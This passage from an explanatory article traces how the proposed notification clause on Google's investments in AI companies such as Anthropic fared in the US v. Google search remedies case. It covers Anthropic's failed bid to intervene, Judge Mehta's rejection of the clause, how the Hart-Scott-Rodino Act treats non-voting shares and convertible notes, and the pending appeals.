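A week later, on 7 March, the plaintiffs replaced the ban with a requirement for prior notification. In its summary of the new draft, the U.S. Department of Justice said that evidence from remedies discovery showed a risk of "unintended consequences in the evolving AI space". It said it was still concerned that Google could use its "sizable capital" to influence AI companies.

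Anthropic's papers may have contributed to this change. They described the kind of harm that the plaintiffs now said they wanted to avoid, and they had reached the court only three weeks earlier. The sealed version also gave the size and terms of the stake. Those terms included Google's lack of voting rights, which made it harder to argue that Google controlled the company.

But the plaintiffs didn't credit Anthropic. In their explanation, they named no company and referred to discovery rather than to anyone's motion. They may already have had some evidence from Anthropic, since they said in their February reply that they needed "additional" documents.

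There are other possible explanations. Google had lobbied the Justice Department to soften its demands, and a new administration had taken office since the first draft. The plaintiffs relaxed other proposals on the same day, including one on the price at which Google would have to supply search ads to competitors, but still demanded that Google sell Chrome.

The New York Times article can't have caused the change, because it appeared four days later. The evidence shows at most that Anthropic's filings were one of several possible influences.

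### Anthropic turns against the notification clause

The new draft removed the threat to Google's existing shares, but Anthropic continued to pursue its motion, and on 14 March it sent Mehta a further report on it.

The plaintiffs answered on 19 March that Anthropic's request was now moot, meaning there was nothing left to decide. MLex's *Anthropic intervention bid in US DOJ's Google search case 'moot,' agency says* (2025) quotes them as calling Anthropic's wish for more Google money a "highly speculative and generalized hope". Two days later the appeals court rejected Apple's attempt to join the case, which also ended Anthropic's plan to follow Apple.

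Mehta denied Anthropic leave to intervene on 3 April. Perlman (2025) reported in *Anthropic Can't Weigh In On Google Search Fix* that the dispute was by then about the notification clause. Mehta wrote that neither company had indicated that Google wanted to invest in Anthropic again. He concluded that the harm Anthropic feared "may therefore never come to pass", as quoted in MLex's *Anthropic denied leave to intervene in US DOJ Google search remedy case* (2025).

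That is hard to reconcile with the sealed papers, which showed that Google had already agreed to lend Anthropic $750 million that September. Thurrott's *Google Quietly Acquired 14 Percent of Anthropic*, based on the Times article, described the loan as money that Google "plans to invest".

Mehta may have meant only new investments, not payments the companies had agreed on in 2023. The plaintiffs had described the clause as covering "future investments". On that reading his statement was accurate, but it left open whether Google would have to report a payment it had promised before the judgment. The statement was out of date about a year later, when, according to Axios' *Google's $40B Anthropic move is Big Tech's latest huge AI bet* (2026), Google made its $10 billion commitment at a $350 billion valuation.

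After Mehta's refusal, Anthropic could still argue its position in an ordinary friend-of-the-court brief, but without sworn testimony from Brown. It filed one on 9 May, the last scheduled day of the hearing, jointly with Engine, which represents startups, and TechNet, a technology trade group. Law360 lists it among more than a dozen such briefs, including ones from the phone maker Motorola and the FTC.

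### What would the clause have required?

The notification clause covered companies that competed with Google in search or search text ads. It also covered any company that controlled a generative AI product or a "search access point", meaning a place, such as a browser, where people start a search. The clause applied to Anthropic because Anthropic makes Claude.

Google would have had to report a plan to do any of the following with such a company:

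- acquire "any interest" in it;
- enter into a joint venture, partnership or collaboration with it; or
- expand an existing one.

The clause would have required Google to give the plaintiffs 30 days' notice of a deal, with the information that companies provide in a federal merger filing. Google could not have completed the deal until 30 days after submitting everything the plaintiffs asked for. The clause gave the plaintiffs no veto, so they would still have had to go to court to stop a deal.

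The clause's procedure came from the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, which requires companies to report large mergers and share purchases to the FTC and the Justice Department before completing them. In 2025 the minimum size for a reportable deal was $126.4 million. Google would not have had to report a deal under the clause if the Act already required it to.

In its post-trial brief, the U.S. Department of Justice (2025) said that the clause would mainly add deals too small for the Act to cover, such as investments in small AI companies. Mehta also described it as a way to reach deals below the Act's minimum size. But Google's investments in Anthropic were far above that minimum, and the $750 million note alone was about six times as large.

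These investments fell outside the Act for a different reason. For share purchases, it covers "voting securities", which let their owner vote for directors now or after conversion. Ordinary non-voting stock doesn't count, however much it costs. A note that converts into voting shares does count, but the rules exempt its purchase, and the later conversion may need a filing instead. If the note converts only into non-voting shares, as the UK's merger regulator said Google's would, the conversion doesn't need a filing either.

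| Type of deal | Report under the Act? | Report under the proposed clause? |
|---|---|---|
| Voting shares above the size limit | Usually | No, because the Act already covers it |
| Voting shares below the size limit | No | Yes |
| Non-voting shares of any value | No | Yes |
| Purchase of a convertible note | No | Probably |
| Conversion of a note into non-voting shares | No | Probably |

The clause would therefore have covered investments like Google's in Anthropic. "Any interest" plainly includes non-voting shares. It probably includes convertible notes too, though the clause could have been clearer. One of the court orders the plaintiffs cited as a model, from the merger of Bayer and Monsanto, expressly listed loans.

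The clause might also have covered some of Anthropic's purchases of cloud services and chips, if a larger supply deal counted as an expanded partnership. That would have burdened Anthropic much more than a duty to report share purchases.

For a company like Anthropic, the clause mattered because of the kind of investment it covered, not the size. The plaintiffs didn't mention non-voting shares when they argued for the clause, and neither did Mehta when he discussed it. The plaintiffs missed a good argument, since Google could use such shares to put billions of dollars into an AI company without filing anything under the Act.

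### The plaintiffs' best argument for notice

The plaintiffs defended advance notice as a way to keep Google from getting around the rest of the judgment by buying into AI companies, because the government could step in before a deal was complete. At closing argument, they added that notice would help them understand a quickly changing market.

The plaintiffs also said that the clause would do little harm to AI companies, which could find other investors and get data, staff and computing power from many sources. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' Remedies Proposed Findings of Fact* (2025) relied on Google's own economic expert, Lorin Hitt, who had testified that "there seems to be a lot of money floating around in AI".

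This is a fair answer to the fear that notification would leave Anthropic short of money, since Anthropic had Amazon and many other backers. But it also weakens the case for the clause, because Google's money gives it less influence over AI companies if they can easily raise money elsewhere. The plaintiffs could reply that Google might use a partnership, rather than money alone, to keep a company from competing in search.

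The plaintiffs cited *Massachusetts v. Microsoft*, a 2004 appeals court decision in the monopoly case against Microsoft, which approved remedies that went beyond the conduct that made the company liable. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' Remedies Responsive Post-Trial Brief* (2025) argues that a remedy is properly tailored if it is a "reasonable means" of restoring competition, even if it doesn't target the same type of conduct.

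They also cited three cases in which courts had approved similar notice duties, but two differences from Google's case weaken that support. All three were consent decrees, settlements that the defendants had accepted, while Google had not agreed to anything. All three cases also arose from mergers or acquisitions, so it made sense to watch the companies' later purchases. The case against Google was about distribution contracts.

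### Mehta's ruling of 2 September 2025

Mehta rejected the clause in about a page. His main reason was that it did not fit the violation, because his finding of liability "involved no anticompetitive acquisition or joint venture by Google". He wrote that a court can't use a remedy to prevent future antitrust violations unrelated to the ones it has found, citing the Supreme Court's decision in *Zenith Radio v. Hazeltine* (1969).

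Mehta also relied on *New York v. Microsoft*, a 2002 decision by another judge in the same court. The states in that case wanted Microsoft to give 60 days' notice of investments in a wide range of industries, including telecommunications, finance and insurance. The judge refused, calling the requirement "so far removed from any liability in this case" that she could not see how it served an antitrust remedy. Mehta said the same was true of the Google clause.

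The comparison with the Microsoft case is imperfect, as Mehta partly acknowledged when he called the Microsoft proposal "significantly broader". The Google clause was limited to search, search ads and products that might replace or lead to a search engine. It is also debatable whether a duty to report a deal and wait 30 days counts as restraining future violations. But Mehta's point about how well the clause fit the violation doesn't depend on the Microsoft case, because the plaintiffs had not shown that Google used investments to maintain its search monopoly.

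Elsewhere in the opinion, Mehta did extend the remedy to AI. He barred exclusive distribution contracts for the Gemini app as well as for Google Search, and he said that Google may not stop its partners from also distributing rival AI products. These rules still dealt with distribution contracts, whereas the notification clause dealt with a different kind of conduct.

Mehta also rejected the plaintiffs' general bans on retaliation and circumvention, partly because they were too vague. He did not call the notification clause vague.

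The judge did not mention Anthropic, the 14 percent stake or the terms of Google's shares when he discussed the clause. His reasoning would have been the same if Google had owned none of the company. The ruling may still help Anthropic in another way, because it bars Google from using its distribution contracts to keep Claude off a partner's phones or browsers.

### The final judgment and the appeals

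Mehta told the two sides to draft a final judgment that matched his opinion. They continued to disagree about how far the remaining rules should reach on AI. In its brief of 17 September, Google (2025) called the plaintiffs' proposals on "GenAI products" "vastly overbroad". The dispute was not about bringing back the notification clause.

The judgment Mehta entered in December 2025 restricts Google's distribution contracts and requires Google to share some search data with competitors, but it doesn't require Google to sell its stake in Anthropic or report new investments. According to the opinion of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, the judgment was to last six years and take effect 60 days after entry, except for the rules setting up a technical committee.

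If Mehta had accepted the clause, it would have taken effect too late to cover the September 2025 loan. But it would have been in force by April 2026, when Google made its much larger commitment, and Google would probably have had to report that deal in advance.

Google appealed in January 2026, and the Justice Department and the states filed a cross-appeal the next month. The appeals court had not ruled by early December. Google's appeal can't restore the notification clause. If the court overturns the finding of liability, the remedies that depend on it would be thrown out too.

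Only the plaintiffs' cross-appeal could revive the clause, and it is unclear whether they have asked for that. Appeals courts usually defer to a trial judge's choice of antitrust remedies, so Mehta's view that the clause didn't fit would be hard to challenge. The plaintiffs would have a better chance against his statement that he lacked the power to order it, because appeals courts decide questions of law for themselves.
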